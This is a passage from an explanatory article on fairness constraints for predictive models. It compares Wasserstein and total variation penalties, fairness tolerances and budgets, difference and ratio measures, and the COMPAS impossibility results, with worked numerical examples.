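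Total variation leads to a different kind of rule, which Generali Lince and colleagues derived in May 2026 for a penalty with weight λ. Moving two scores closer together earns nothing unless they become equal. The model therefore either merges a pair completely or leaves it alone, and it merges when

r_A · r_B · gap² ≤ λ

With equal groups and λ = 5, the condition is gap² ≤ 20, so pairs less than about 4.5 points apart merge at their midpoint. The best pairing for this penalty allows the merges that change scores the least. It need not match people by rank, though it does in the example.

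The table applies the rules to the ten scores. In the Wasserstein rows, the tolerance is half the baseline distance. The last column gives the rise in mean squared error, assuming the baseline model is the best possible predictor.

| Requirement | Gaps left | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ | TV | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 4 | 5.10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Halve W₂ | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 5 | 2 | 2.55 | 5 | 1 | 1.63 |
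| Halve W₁ | 0, 0, 0.67, 1.67, 7.67 | 2 | 3.52 | 7.67 | 0.6 | 1.07 |
| Halve W∞ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3.32 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| TV penalty, λ = 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 4.47 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| Exact parity | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.50 |

Three of the relaxed models have a W₁ of exactly 2, but the gaps in their top fifth are 5, 7.67 and 10. If a developer reports only that the average gap has halved, the worst-affected people may still have gained nothing. The total variation column, by contrast, shows no improvement for the model that halves every gap, because it stays at 1.

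Where the groups differ also affects which scores a rule changes. One of Wang's simulations added a bonus to the scores of some people in one group, so that the groups differed most among high scorers. In a typical run, the order infinity rule left about 62% of ranks unchanged and adjusted scores in the upper tail. When the groups differed at nearly every rank, all three rules changed scores across most of the distribution.

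To keep the weighted average fixed, each group's score has to move in proportion to the other group's share of the population, so the smaller group gets the larger adjustment. If group A makes up 80% of applicants, closing a 10-point gap lowers A's score by 2 points and raises B's by 8. This minimises total error because fewer people receive the large change, but it concentrates the prediction error on the minority. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three groups, where the smallest group (20% of the sample) moved almost three times as far as the largest (51%).

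### What a small value guarantees

These penalties measure distances between the groups' score distributions, so a small value means that the distributions are close. Generali Lince and colleagues preserve this property in a harder setting, where the model does not receive the group attribute when it makes a prediction, for example because a lender is forbidden to collect it.

Their method works with the chance that a person with characteristics x belongs to each group. It computes

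d(x) = P(group A | x) / r_A − P(group B | x) / r_B

which is positive if those characteristics are more common in group A and negative if they are more common in group B. People with positive values form one side of the comparison and people with negative values form the other, each weighted by the size of d(x). The penalty is the distance between the two sides' predictions, multiplied by the share of the groups that does not overlap.

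For total variation, this penalty equals the true distance between the groups. For the square of W₂, it is equal to or larger than the true value. The penalty is calculated from one particular pairing of the groups, which pairs the overlapping part with itself, which adds nothing to the total, and then pairs the remainder. The true distance uses the best possible pairing, so it cannot exceed the penalty. The penalty may therefore exaggerate a disparity, but a small penalty always means a small distance. Generali Lince and colleagues also bound the exaggeration, which disappears when x reveals the group completely.

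How useful the guarantee is depends on what the developer wants to limit. Total variation limits the difference in acceptance rates at every cut-off, so a value of 0.2 means that no cut-off can produce a difference of more than 20 percentage points. The Wasserstein distances limit differences in scores, and a small difference in scores can still produce a large difference in acceptance rates when many people have similar scores. After the order 2 rule halves every gap in the example, the top scores are 97.5 in group A and 92.5 in group B, and a cut-off of 95 still admits a fifth of group A and nobody from group B.

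Chzhen and Schreuder prove that a limit on scores does carry over to cut-offs if scores are not too tightly bunched. Their measure of unfairness, U, averages each group's squared W₂ from a common middle distribution. They compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, take the largest difference at any cut-off, and show that the sum of these differences over the groups is at most

constant × U^(1/4)

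The constant grows with the peak density of the scores and with the rarity of the smallest group. Because the limit scales with the fourth root of U, U has to fall to a sixteenth of its value to halve the limit. A developer who cares about one cut-off would do better to measure the acceptance rates there.

All these guarantees apply to the true distributions, but developers work with estimates. Wang's fitted curves met their tolerances on the calibration data to within rounding error. On new data, a gap remained even when the tolerance was zero, because the adjustment relied on ranks estimated from another sample. For Californian incomes with three racial groups, setting the tolerance to zero reduced the largest gap between any two groups on new data from 0.279 to 0.082.

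When the model does not know the group, the group probabilities are another source of error. Generali Lince and colleagues added random noise to these probabilities while requiring exact parity. The disparity grew back towards its baseline level but the prediction error hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.

A common shortcut is to guess each person's group and enforce parity between the guessed groups. This can make the fairness guarantee meaningless again, as Generali Lince and colleagues prove with a small example. Their model satisfies exact parity between the guessed groups, yet 40% of one true group and 60% of the other score in the lower half of the range.

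### The developer still has to choose the weight

No penalty chooses its own weight. A formula that measures the disparity perfectly has almost no effect if λ is small enough.

For a penalty on the square of W₂, with the group known, each gap shrinks to a fixed share of its original size:

share of each gap that remains = r_A · r_B / (r_A · r_B + λ)

When the groups are the same size, a penalty with λ = 0.25 leaves half of every gap, and one with λ = 0.0025 leaves 99%. A developer who used λ = 0.0025 could still truthfully say that the training objective penalized the true distance between groups.

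The same weight also has different effects in different populations. If one group makes up 85% of the population, λ = 0.25 leaves about a third of each gap instead of half.

The total variation penalty can fail more abruptly. In the example, merging the closest pair adds 0.25 to those people's average squared error, so any λ below 0.25 changes no scores, while any λ above 25 produces exact parity. These thresholds also depend on the units. If the lender divides every score by 100, a weight of 5, which previously left the top pair untouched, merges every pair, and the lender would need a weight of 0.0005 to get the original result. The penalty on the square of W₂ avoids this problem because it and the prediction error change by the same factor.

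The developer can at least use theory to calculate how much error each choice adds. Chzhen and Schreuder show that, under squared error, the best model that leaves a share s of every gap adds (1 − s)² times as much error as exact parity does. Halving every gap therefore adds a quarter as much error, which in the table is 1.63 instead of 6.50.

The size of a reduction in U can also mislead. Halving U raises error by only about 8.6% of the increase needed to eliminate U entirely, and they describe the resulting predictor as twice as fair. But U is a squared quantity, so a 50% reduction in U shrinks each person's gap by only 29%, to √0.5, or 71%, of its original size.

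### What happened on real data

Generali Lince and colleagues turned their formulas into an algorithm called FAUST (Fairness for Aware and Unaware SeTtings). It adjusts the predictions of an existing model and does not retrain it:

1. Estimate each person's baseline prediction and the value d(x).
2. Pair people with positive d(x) and people with negative d(x), choosing the pairing with the lowest total cost under the chosen penalty.
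3. Give each pair its new predictions from the closed-form rule.
4. Train a second model to reproduce these new predictions from the baseline prediction and d(x), so that the method also works for people outside the sample.

The experiments used two standard datasets. Law School has records of 20,649 American law students, about 85% of them White, and the task is to predict their first-year grades. The groups are White and non-White students. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, and the task is to predict their violent crime rates. The groups are majority-White communities and communities with another majority.

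The baseline was ordinary linear regression. The researchers repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They compared FAUST with FairReg, which chooses predictions from a fixed grid by stochastic optimisation, and with FRAPPÉ, which trains a small neural network to correct the baseline's predictions. They also tried the shortcut of guessing each person's group.

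The table gives the results when every method aims for exact parity. All figures are relative to the baseline model, so an error of 1.05 is 5% higher than the baseline's, and a distance of 0.11 is 11% of the baseline's.

| Method | Law School: error | W₂ | TV | Communities: error | W₂ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
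| Guessed groups | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| FAUST, group unknown | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| FAUST, group known | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Among the methods that are not given the group, FAUST left the smallest W₂ on both datasets. Its advantage over FairReg in total variation was within the spread between splits. The ranking on error is less certain. In a second benchmark on Communities and Crime, which also used a linear baseline, FairReg had slightly lower error than FAUST (0.043 against 0.045) but left more than twice the W₂.

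Using guessed groups worked worst on a third dataset, Adult, where the task was to predict age and the groups were men and women. One version of the shortcut left 85% of the original W₂. Another averaged the two groups' adjustments, weighted by each person's estimated group probabilities, and increased W₂ by 10%.

Compared with the error of a constant predictor, the losses from parity on Law School and Communities and Crime are more similar than the percentage increases in error suggest. On Law School, parity raised the error by only 5%, but the baseline's error was about 0.009 and a constant predictor's is 0.0101, so parity removed roughly half of the baseline's advantage. On Communities and Crime, the error roughly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.045, and a constant predictor's error is 0.055, so about two-thirds of the advantage disappeared. Both models still have lower error than a constant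 predictor.

Exact parity did produce a nearly constant predictor in one of the paper's simulations, where the groups were almost indistinguishable and the group attribute was withheld. FAUST pulled all predictions towards the overall average and greatly increased the error, although the baseline model was already close to parity. Even a modest tolerance would have left the baseline model unchanged.

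For relaxed requirements, the researchers varied λ and plotted error against the remaining distance. Models with a squared W₂ penalty had better trade-offs than those with a total variation penalty, even when fairness was measured by total variation. This is surprising because, in theory, the total variation rule is the best possible for its own measure.

The theory, however, assumes known distributions, while the last step of FAUST has to learn the rule from examples. The order 2 rule is smooth, but the total variation rule jumps. It can merge one person's prediction with a partner's and leave another person's unchanged, even when the two people had almost the same baseline prediction. A learned approximation smooths out these jumps, so pairs that should have become equal end up slightly apart. The researchers also calculated total variation by sorting predictions into 50 bins, so two predictions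 that are only close can count as equal. This favours a rule that moves everyone closer together. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them. The finding is a good reason to try the order 2 penalty first, even for a developer who wants a low total variation distance.

The choice between order 1 and order 2 mainly affects which people keep a gap, and it may make little difference to accuracy. Wang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income for about 207,000 Californian adults and compared White with non-White adults. With a tolerance of about half the baseline distance, the order 1 rule recovered 61.6% of the accuracy lost under exact parity, and the order 2 rule recovered 61.4%.

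### Are these penalties egalitarian and sufficientarian?

Generali Lince and colleagues argue that the choice of penalty expresses a view about justice. They call the order 2 penalty egalitarian because it treats inequality as "a shared societal burden" and reduces it for everyone, citing John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They call the total variation penalty sufficientarian because it achieves equality for as many people as possible but allows large gaps for the rest, citing Harry Frankfurt's essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987).

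The sufficientarian label does not fit the total variation penalty. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that inequality among people who have enough is not important in itself. A sufficientarian therefore needs a threshold for "enough" and gives special concern to people below it. The penalty has no such threshold, and its merging rule depends on the size of a gap, not on whether the scores are high or low.

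In the example, the people left with a gap score 90 and 100, so a sufficientarian might not mind. But if the 10-point gap were in the lowest fifth, with scores of 50 and 40, the same penalty would merge the four better-off pairs and leave the person on 40 where they were. A merger can also reduce the number of people who have enough. In the original example, the lowest pair start on 51 and 50 and both end up on 50.5, so if the threshold were 51, one of them would have enough before the adjustment and neither would afterwards. The penalty produces strict equality for some people, the ideal that Frankfurt's essay criticises.

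The egalitarian label fits better, since the order 2 penalty counts every gap as bad and larger gaps as worse. But it measures gaps only between counterparts in the two groups, so inequality within a group does not count and can grow. In the example, halving the gaps with the order 2 rule widens the range of group B's scores from 50–90 to 50.25–92.5. The smaller group's scores also move further, so the burden is not shared equally.

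Rawls is also awkward to cite in support of this penalty. His difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, so it is about how the worst-off people fare rather than how far apart two groups are. The order 2 penalty would be the same for a gap of a given size whether or not the gap helped them.

Both philosophical positions are also about goods that people receive, such as income or welfare. A predicted crime rate for a town is not a good, and a higher prediction may harm its residents. In the same paper, Generali Lince and colleagues use the plainer terms "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous", which describe the difference accurately. The order 2 penalty spreads the remaining disparity over everyone in proportion to their original gap, while the total variation penalty concentrates it in the pairs that were furthest apart. Whether either pattern is just depends on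 who bears the disparity and what the score is used to decide.

### Objections to distance-based penalties

Charpentier and colleagues accept that methods based on moving distributions are elegant and can give strong guarantees, but call them brittle in practice. They say that the result depends on how the developer measures the cost of moving a score, that outliers can distort it, and that it may be poor when scores form several clusters or when one group is much larger than the other. They raise these objections in their introduction to motivate their own method, which requires parity at a few cut-offs, and do not test them there.

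To check the objection about outliers, suppose a data error raises group A's top score from 100 to 190, making the largest gap 100. W₂ rises from 5.1 to 44.8. A developer who keeps the earlier tolerance of 2.55 must now shrink every gap to 6% of its size. The 4-point gap in the fourth fifth, which would have become 2, becomes 0.23. One extreme score has changed everyone else's adjustment and increased the loss of accuracy.

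The order 1 rule has the same weakness, since a tolerance of 2 now removes the other four gaps. The order infinity rule doesn't, because its cap of 5 leaves the other gaps at 1, 2, 3 and 4, as before.

The order 2 method is also much less fragile when the developer uses a penalty instead of a tolerance. With λ = 0.25, the formula halves every gap regardless of the others, so the four ordinary gaps still become 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the extreme one becomes 50. A total variation penalty with λ = 5 also treats the first four pairs as before and leaves the 100-point gap unchanged. The objection is therefore strongest against a fixed tolerance on W₁ or W₂, because with a penalty the outlier's own gap stays large but doesn't affect other people's scores.

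The objection about moving a score applies more widely, because the choice of scale can decide who gets parity. Suppose a model predicts incomes of $20,000 and $22,000 for a pair of low earners, and $200,000 and $210,000 for a pair of high earners. The high earners have the larger gap in dollars ($10,000 against $2,000), but the low earners have the larger gap in logarithms (about 0.095 against 0.049). A total variation penalty that merges only one pair would merge the low earners if the model predicts dollars and the high earners if it predicts logarithms. The pair that the order infinity cap acts on first would also change with the scale. Researchers often predict the logarithm of income for statistical reasons, as Wang and colleagues did, but that decision also determines which people keep their gap when the model has one of these penalties.

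## How wide can a tolerance be before it demands nothing?

A tolerance has no effect once it is as wide as the baseline model's gap. That gap varies so much between datasets that the same tolerance can be strict on one and have no effect on another. The table gives figures for ordinary linear regression from the benchmarks of Generali Lince and colleagues, who rescaled every outcome to run from −1 to 1. The third column shows the largest difference between groups in the share scoring above a cut-off, over a grid of 50 cut-offs.

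| Dataset | Baseline W₂ | Largest difference at a cut-off | Effect of requiring W₂ ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.024 | 23 points | None |
| Law School | 0.028 | 28 points | None |
| Communities and Crime | 0.310 | 62 points | Every gap shrinks to 16% of its size |

The last entry assumes that the developer knows each person's group and uses the order 2 rule, which multiplies every gap by 0.05/0.310. By the formula for squared error, this adds about 70% as much error as full parity would. On Law School, the original model already meets the same tolerance, so the developer can release it unchanged.

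The original Law School model is still far from parity. The share of students above one cut-off differs by 28 percentage points between White and non-White students, because many predictions lie close together. A tolerance of 0.05 on the difference at each cut-off would be active on all three datasets.

### When a tolerance is inactive

Whether a tolerance demands anything depends on the baseline model as well as the dataset. When Generali Lince and colleagues replaced linear regression on the Law School dataset with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the largest difference at a cut-off fell from 28 points to 18. A developer would have to adjust the linear model to meet a 20-point tolerance, but not the boosted one.

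With several groups, a tolerance can constrain some pairs of groups but not others. Wang and colleagues simulated three groups with low, middle and high outcomes and limited the distance between every pair. Once the tolerance exceeded about a third of the largest baseline gap, only the distance between the low and high groups still reached the limit.

Predictions can change even when a tolerance is inactive, so the reliable way to tell whether it is active is to compare the baseline gap with ε. The method of Wang and colleagues replaces each score with the value at the same rank on an adjusted curve. It estimates the ranks from a sample, so this step can alter predictions slightly even when the curve has not changed. In their Californian income data, the code skips the step when the tolerance is inactive, and the share of variation in income that the model explains (R²) then rises from 0.5809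 to 0.5817. That rise is about a tenth of the drop in R² caused by exact parity, and Wang and colleagues warn that relaxing the constraint does not account for all of it.

An inactive tolerance can still be useful as a ceiling. With a gap of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.25, the bank doesn't have to change anything today, but it would have to act if a retrained model had a gap of 0.30. However, the bank can't claim that the tolerance has reduced any disparity so far.

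The ceiling is also worthless if no possible model could exceed it. Suppose the bank knows only whether each applicant owns a home, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B do. If it accepts a share a of owners and a smaller share b of everyone else, the parity gap is

(0.6 − 0.4) · (a − b) = 0.2 · (a − b)

No rule based on home ownership can produce a gap above 0.20, so a tolerance of 0.20 permits every model. A tolerance of 0 demands exact parity, which requires a = b, so the bank must ignore the only thing it knows. Any tolerance that rules out some models but still allows a useful one therefore lies between 0 and 0.20. At 0.05, for example, the bank can accept owners at a rate up to 25 percentage points higher than other applicants.

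Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, prove a general version of the zero-tolerance result, giving conditions under which an output independent of the group cannot carry any information about the task. They therefore allow some dependence and measure it by mutual information, which is how much knowing a person's output reduces uncertainty about their group.

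This measure cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about group membership, known as the entropy of the group attribute, so the researchers keep ε below that entropy. For two equal groups the entropy is 1 bit. If one group makes up 1% of the population, it is only 0.08 bits, and a tolerance of 0.1 bits would allow a bank to accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. A tolerance far below the entropy can also have no effect. Acceptance rates of 50% and 30% in equal groups correspond to about 0.03 bits, so a tolerance of 0.05 bits would not require the bank to narrow its 20-point gap.

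### Differences and ratios

For yes/no decisions, the developer can limit either the difference between acceptance rates or their ratio. The two can give opposite verdicts.

| Acceptance rates | Difference | Ratio of acceptance rates | Rejection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 0.5% | 1.5 points | 0.25 | 98% and 99.5% | 0.98 |
| 50% and 30% | 20 points | 0.60 | 50% and 70% | 0.71 |
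| 90% and 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | 10% and 25% | 0.40 |

The first pair of rates easily passes a five-point tolerance, although members of one group are four times as likely to succeed as members of the other. The last pair fails that tolerance but passes the 80% ratio used in American employment law, even though one group is rejected two and a half times as often as the other.

If the higher acceptance rate is p, a tolerance of ε on the difference lets the selection-rate ratio fall to

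1 − ε/p

A limit of ε on the difference between two groups' acceptance rates becomes weaker as acceptance becomes rarer. When the higher rate, p, is no larger than ε, the other rate can be zero. An employer that hires 5% of one group could therefore meet a five-point tolerance while hiring nobody from the other. A minimum ratio t between the rates has the opposite weakness, because it allows a difference of up to (1 − t) · p, which is largest when nearly everyone is accepted. With t = 0.8, a benefits office could approve every claim from one group and turn down a fifth of the claims from the other.

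The ratio also depends on whether the developer counts acceptances or rejections, while the difference is the same size either way. For a scarce opportunity such as a scholarship, it makes sense to compare acceptance rates. For something most people receive, such as a basic bank account, rejection rates are usually more informative.

The difference between acceptance rates shows more clearly than their ratio how many people a disparity affects. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 1.5 percentage points corresponds to 150 people and a gap of 15 points to 1,500. The difference is also more stable in small samples when acceptance is rare. With 200 applicants in each group, rates of 2% and 0.5% mean four acceptances and one. One more acceptance in the second group would raise the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 but change the difference by only half a point. Setting limits on both measures avoids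 the worst failures of each.

### Tolerances relative to the baseline

Chzhen and Schreuder avoid inactive constraints by tying the requirement to the baseline. With f* for the baseline model, which they take to be the best possible predictor, they require

U(f) ≤ α · U(f*)

where U is the average squared W₂ distance between each group's scores and a common middle distribution. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1.

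The most accurate model that meets this requirement has a simple form. Let D be the square root of U(f*), so D is a distance in the same units as the scores. Let f₀ be the most accurate predictor with exact parity.

1. Moving from f* to f₀ changes the predictions by a root-mean-square amount of exactly D. This is a known theorem for squared error, and it puts accuracy and fairness on the same scale.
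2. Suppose another model f changes the baseline's predictions by an amount m and leaves a distance d between the groups and their middle distribution. Going from f* to f and then on to parity is one way of reaching parity. It cannot be shorter than the most direct way, so m + d ≥ D.
3. The requirement allows d to be at most √α · D, so every compliant model has m ≥ (1 − √α) · D.
4. The mixture √α · f* + (1 − √α) · f₀ changes the predictions by exactly this minimum. It also multiplies every gap by √α, which makes its unfairness exactly α · U(f*).

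Therefore, no compliant model can be more accurate than the mixture. The added error is m², or (1 − √α)² times the error added by exact parity. A developer who has both predictors can produce any compromise between them by averaging, without training another model.

| α | Weight on the baseline, and share of each gap left | Added error, as a share of exact parity's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 9% |
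| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 81% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Chzhen and Schreuder argue that α has a clear practical meaning and that ε is "not intuitive". But because U is a squared distance, halving the gaps requires α = 0.25, which reduces accuracy almost three times as much as α = 0.5 does.

In theory, halving the baseline gap should recover 75% of the accuracy lost under exact parity. Wang and colleagues recovered 74.7% in their three-group simulation but only about 61% with the Californian income data, where the baseline was a fitted model and the group distributions were estimates.

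### Absolute or relative?

A relative requirement forces some change whenever the baseline has a gap, but it doesn't limit how large the remaining gap can be. Halving the gap lowers it from 0.028 to 0.014 on Law School and from 0.310 to 0.155 on Communities and Crime. The adjusted Communities and Crime model still has a gap more than five times as large as the Law School model had before any adjustment.

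A tolerance set relative to a baseline also favors companies that start with a larger gap. A company whose first model has a gap of 0.40 can halve it to 0.20 and report a 50% improvement. A competitor whose unadjusted model already had a gap of 0.20 would have to reach 0.10 to make the same claim. Chzhen and Schreuder's theory rules this out by defining the baseline as the best possible predictor, which is unique, but in practice the company chooses its own baseline.

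An absolute tolerance treats both companies alike, but it depends on the outcome's units. A limit of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 is equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so a value copied from another project may have a quite different effect. Rescaling the outcome doesn't affect α.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set their absolute tolerance to fractions of the baseline gap. This is sensible for drawing a trade-off curve because it guarantees that the tolerances cover the full range from exact parity to no change. But it provides no basis for judging whether any point on the curve is acceptable.

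A developer can also impose both kinds of limit:

remaining gap ≤ the smaller of ε and s · (baseline gap)

With ε = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the limit is 0.014 on Law School and 0.05 on Communities and Crime. The relative part keeps the requirement active, and the absolute part stops the limit from becoming too large when the baseline is very unequal. Reporting the baseline gap alongside the final one lets readers judge how much the gap shrank and how much remains.

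### What a penalty weight does not promise

A developer who uses a penalty may report its weight λ as if it were a level of fairness. Chzhen and Schreuder show what λ really determines. If the objective is squared error plus λ · U(f), the best model is the same mixture as before, with

α = 1 / (1 + λ)²

Each gap therefore shrinks to 1/(1 + λ) of its original size. The weight acts as a relative requirement and has the same weakness. With λ = 1, the remaining distance is 0.014 on Law School and 0.155 on Communities and Crime.

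To guarantee that the distance ends up no larger than ε, the developer needs

λ ≥ (baseline distance)/ε − 1

For ε = 0.05, this comes to 5.2 on Communities and Crime. On Law School the result is negative, so no penalty is needed. In both cases the developer has to measure the baseline gap before choosing λ. If new data later double the baseline gap, the gap that remains under the same λ also doubles, while a fixed tolerance would keep the remaining gap at the same level.

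The number also depends on how the penalty is written. Generali Lince and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the two groups, which is four times Chzhen and Schreuder's U when the groups are equal in size. A weight of 0.25 on the squared distance then has the same effect as a weight of 1 on U, but the conversion is different for unequal groups. Readers can tell almost nothing about the result from λ without the formula, the group sizes and the baseline gap. All this assumes squared error and continuous scores.

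### How much data does a promise need?

A tolerance is a promise about the population, but the developer sees only a sample. Chzhen and Schreuder work out the consequences for a linear model in which each group has its own constant added to the outcome. To keep the promise α with high probability, the developer puts less weight on the baseline than √α:

weight = √α · (1 − e/û)

where û is the estimated baseline distance and e is a margin for sampling error. With ten features, two groups, 10,000 people and 95% confidence, their formula makes e about a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome. If û is no larger than e, the weight is zero and the method imposes exact parity. A relative promise about a small disparity can thus turn into the strictest requirement possible, simply because the data cannot show how small the disparity is. The loss of accuracy is then small too,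 since there was little to correct.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) studies an absolute promise, which they call an unfairness budget. They require counterfactual fairness, which in their model means that the groups' predictions have the same distribution among people with the same underlying ability. Nobody observes ability directly, so developers estimate it from the data. The method divides ability into intervals, matches the groups' scores within each interval, and mixes the result with the original predictions. The developer sets a budget B for the average squared distance.

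They prove that the method meets the budget with high probability if the sample is large enough and B is at least

δ* = 40 · M² · (L · K · log 2K)^(1/3) · (log n / n)^(1/3)

Here M is the largest size a prediction can have, K is the number of groups, n is the sample size, and L limits how quickly the distribution of scores changes with ability. Because of the cube root, halving δ* takes roughly eight times as much data. There is also a proof that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a fundamentally faster rate.

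The constant of 40 makes the guarantee very weak for samples of ordinary size. With two equal groups, predictions between −1 and 1, and L = 1 (the value for the best predictor on the paper's artificial data), δ* is roughly 4.4 for 20,000 people, about the size of the Law School dataset. But the average squared distance cannot exceed 1 under these conditions, even if everyone in one group scores −1 and everyone in the other scores 1. Every model therefore meets even the smallest budget the theorem can guarantee. It takes about 2.6 million people for δ* to drop below 1.

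This is a worst-case formula, and the method does much better in practice. On the law school data, using a causal model to estimate ability, it reduced unfairness to less than 1% of the baseline's and increased the typical prediction error by about 5%. The only evidence for fairness in that experiment is the measured result, because the theorem adds nothing at that sample size.

Even with unlimited data, the rule for meeting the budget is cautious. It gives the baseline a weight of

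(B − δ*) / (2 · estimated baseline unfairness)

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose δ* is negligible and the budget is half of the baseline's unfairness. The weight is then 0.25, which leaves only a sixteenth of the unfairness. The loss of accuracy is 56% of exact parity's, when the best model within the budget would lose 9%. If the budget equals the baseline's unfairness, the baseline already complies, but the rule halves every gap anyway.

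The paper is inconsistent about budgets smaller than δ*. The algorithm gives the baseline no weight and applies the full correction, while the proof sketch gives the baseline full weight and leaves the predictions unchanged. The full correction is safer, but neither approach is guaranteed to meet the budget.

### Is there a principled tolerance?

None of these papers recommends a particular tolerance. Wang and colleagues and Zamani and colleagues leave ε to the user, and the unfairness budget is an input to the algorithm. Software needs a default, and Fairlearn's tools for training fair classifiers use a difference of 0.01 if the developer sets no bound. The documentation cites backwards compatibility, which is a reason to keep the default but has no bearing on whether a one-point gap is acceptable in lending or hiring. The law's 80% ratio applies to selection rates and has no direct equivalent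 for distances between scores.

Sampling error limits how small a tolerance a developer can check. If two groups both have acceptance rates near 40% and each has 200 applicants, the measured difference can be off by 10 points. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the margin is about 2 points. A developer therefore cannot verify a five-point tolerance with the smaller groups but reasonably can with the larger ones. Sampling error does not justify a wide tolerance, though, because a company could then gain more freedom to discriminate by collecting less data.

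Researchers discuss lost accuracy more than any other basis for choosing a tolerance. Chzhen and Schreuder suggest drawing the whole curve of accuracy against unfairness, which requires only an estimate of the baseline's unfairness. Along the curve, each further reduction in unfairness loses more accuracy than the one before. Removing the first tenth of every gap accounts for 1% of the total accuracy loss, and removing the last tenth accounts for 19%. This is a good argument for stopping short of exact parity, but it doesn't determine where to stop, because the loss rises steadily, with no natural break in the curve.

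Wang and colleagues advise choosing the tolerance on validation data, which the developer has kept out of training. This shows how the gap and the accuracy carry over to new people. But the most accurate setting will usually be a loose tolerance or no constraint at all, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

The effect on the people concerned is a better basis for setting a tolerance, when it is measurable. Liu and colleagues describe an outcome curve, which shows how a group's average credit score changes as the lender accepts a larger share of the group. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 20. Group B consists of five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of repaying, and the lender accepts the safest borrowers first.

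| Share of group B that gets a loan | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group B's average score | +1.4 | +2.2 | +1.8 | +0.2 | −2.6 |

If the bank would otherwise lend to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the gap is 60 points. Raising group B's rate to 80% gives exact parity but leaves the group worse off than under the original policy, because many of the new borrowers default. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. If group A's rate stays at 80% and the bank lends no more to group B than the rule requires, a tolerance of 40 points gives group B the largest improvement.

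This reasoning produces a number, but it needs a reliable model of what happens to borrowers. Liu and colleagues assume that rejection doesn't change a person's score on average, and they find that parity is less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. They also point out that a lender with an accurate model of outcomes can directly choose the lending rate that helps the group most, subject to a limit on lost profit, and would then not need a parity tolerance.

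## Does a small margin let conflicting fairness criteria hold together?

The best argument for a tolerance is that some fairness criteria cannot all hold exactly at once. A developer who wants all of them has to relax at least one, and a margin of a few percentage points may be enough.

This conflict drew wide attention in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and it was almost mathematically certain that they would occur together.

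### Why the criteria conflict

Here the positive class is people who reoffend, and a positive decision is a high-risk flag. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. Equality of opportunity means that this rate is equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

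Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties these four numbers together:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If 300 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend and the tool has a false negative rate of 30%, it flags 210 of them. At 70% precision, those 210 are 70% of all flags, so the tool also flags 90 of the 700 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 12.9%. If 400 of 1,000 people in group B reoffend, the same precision and false negative rate give 280 correct flags and 120 wrong ones. The false positive rate is then 120 out of 600, or 20%.

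If two groups have different base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates make their false positive rates unequal, unless the tool makes no false positives or correctly flags no one. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual disparity was larger because the false negative rates also differed.

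Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every score.
- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

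The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders, then

(1 − p) · x + p · y = p

Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. When the base rates differ, the only values that satisfy both groups' equations are x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

### How much a margin helps

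Return to groups A and B, and suppose the tool becomes slightly more precise for group B.

| | Base rate | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 70% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Group B, equal precision | 40% | 70% | 30% | 20.0% |
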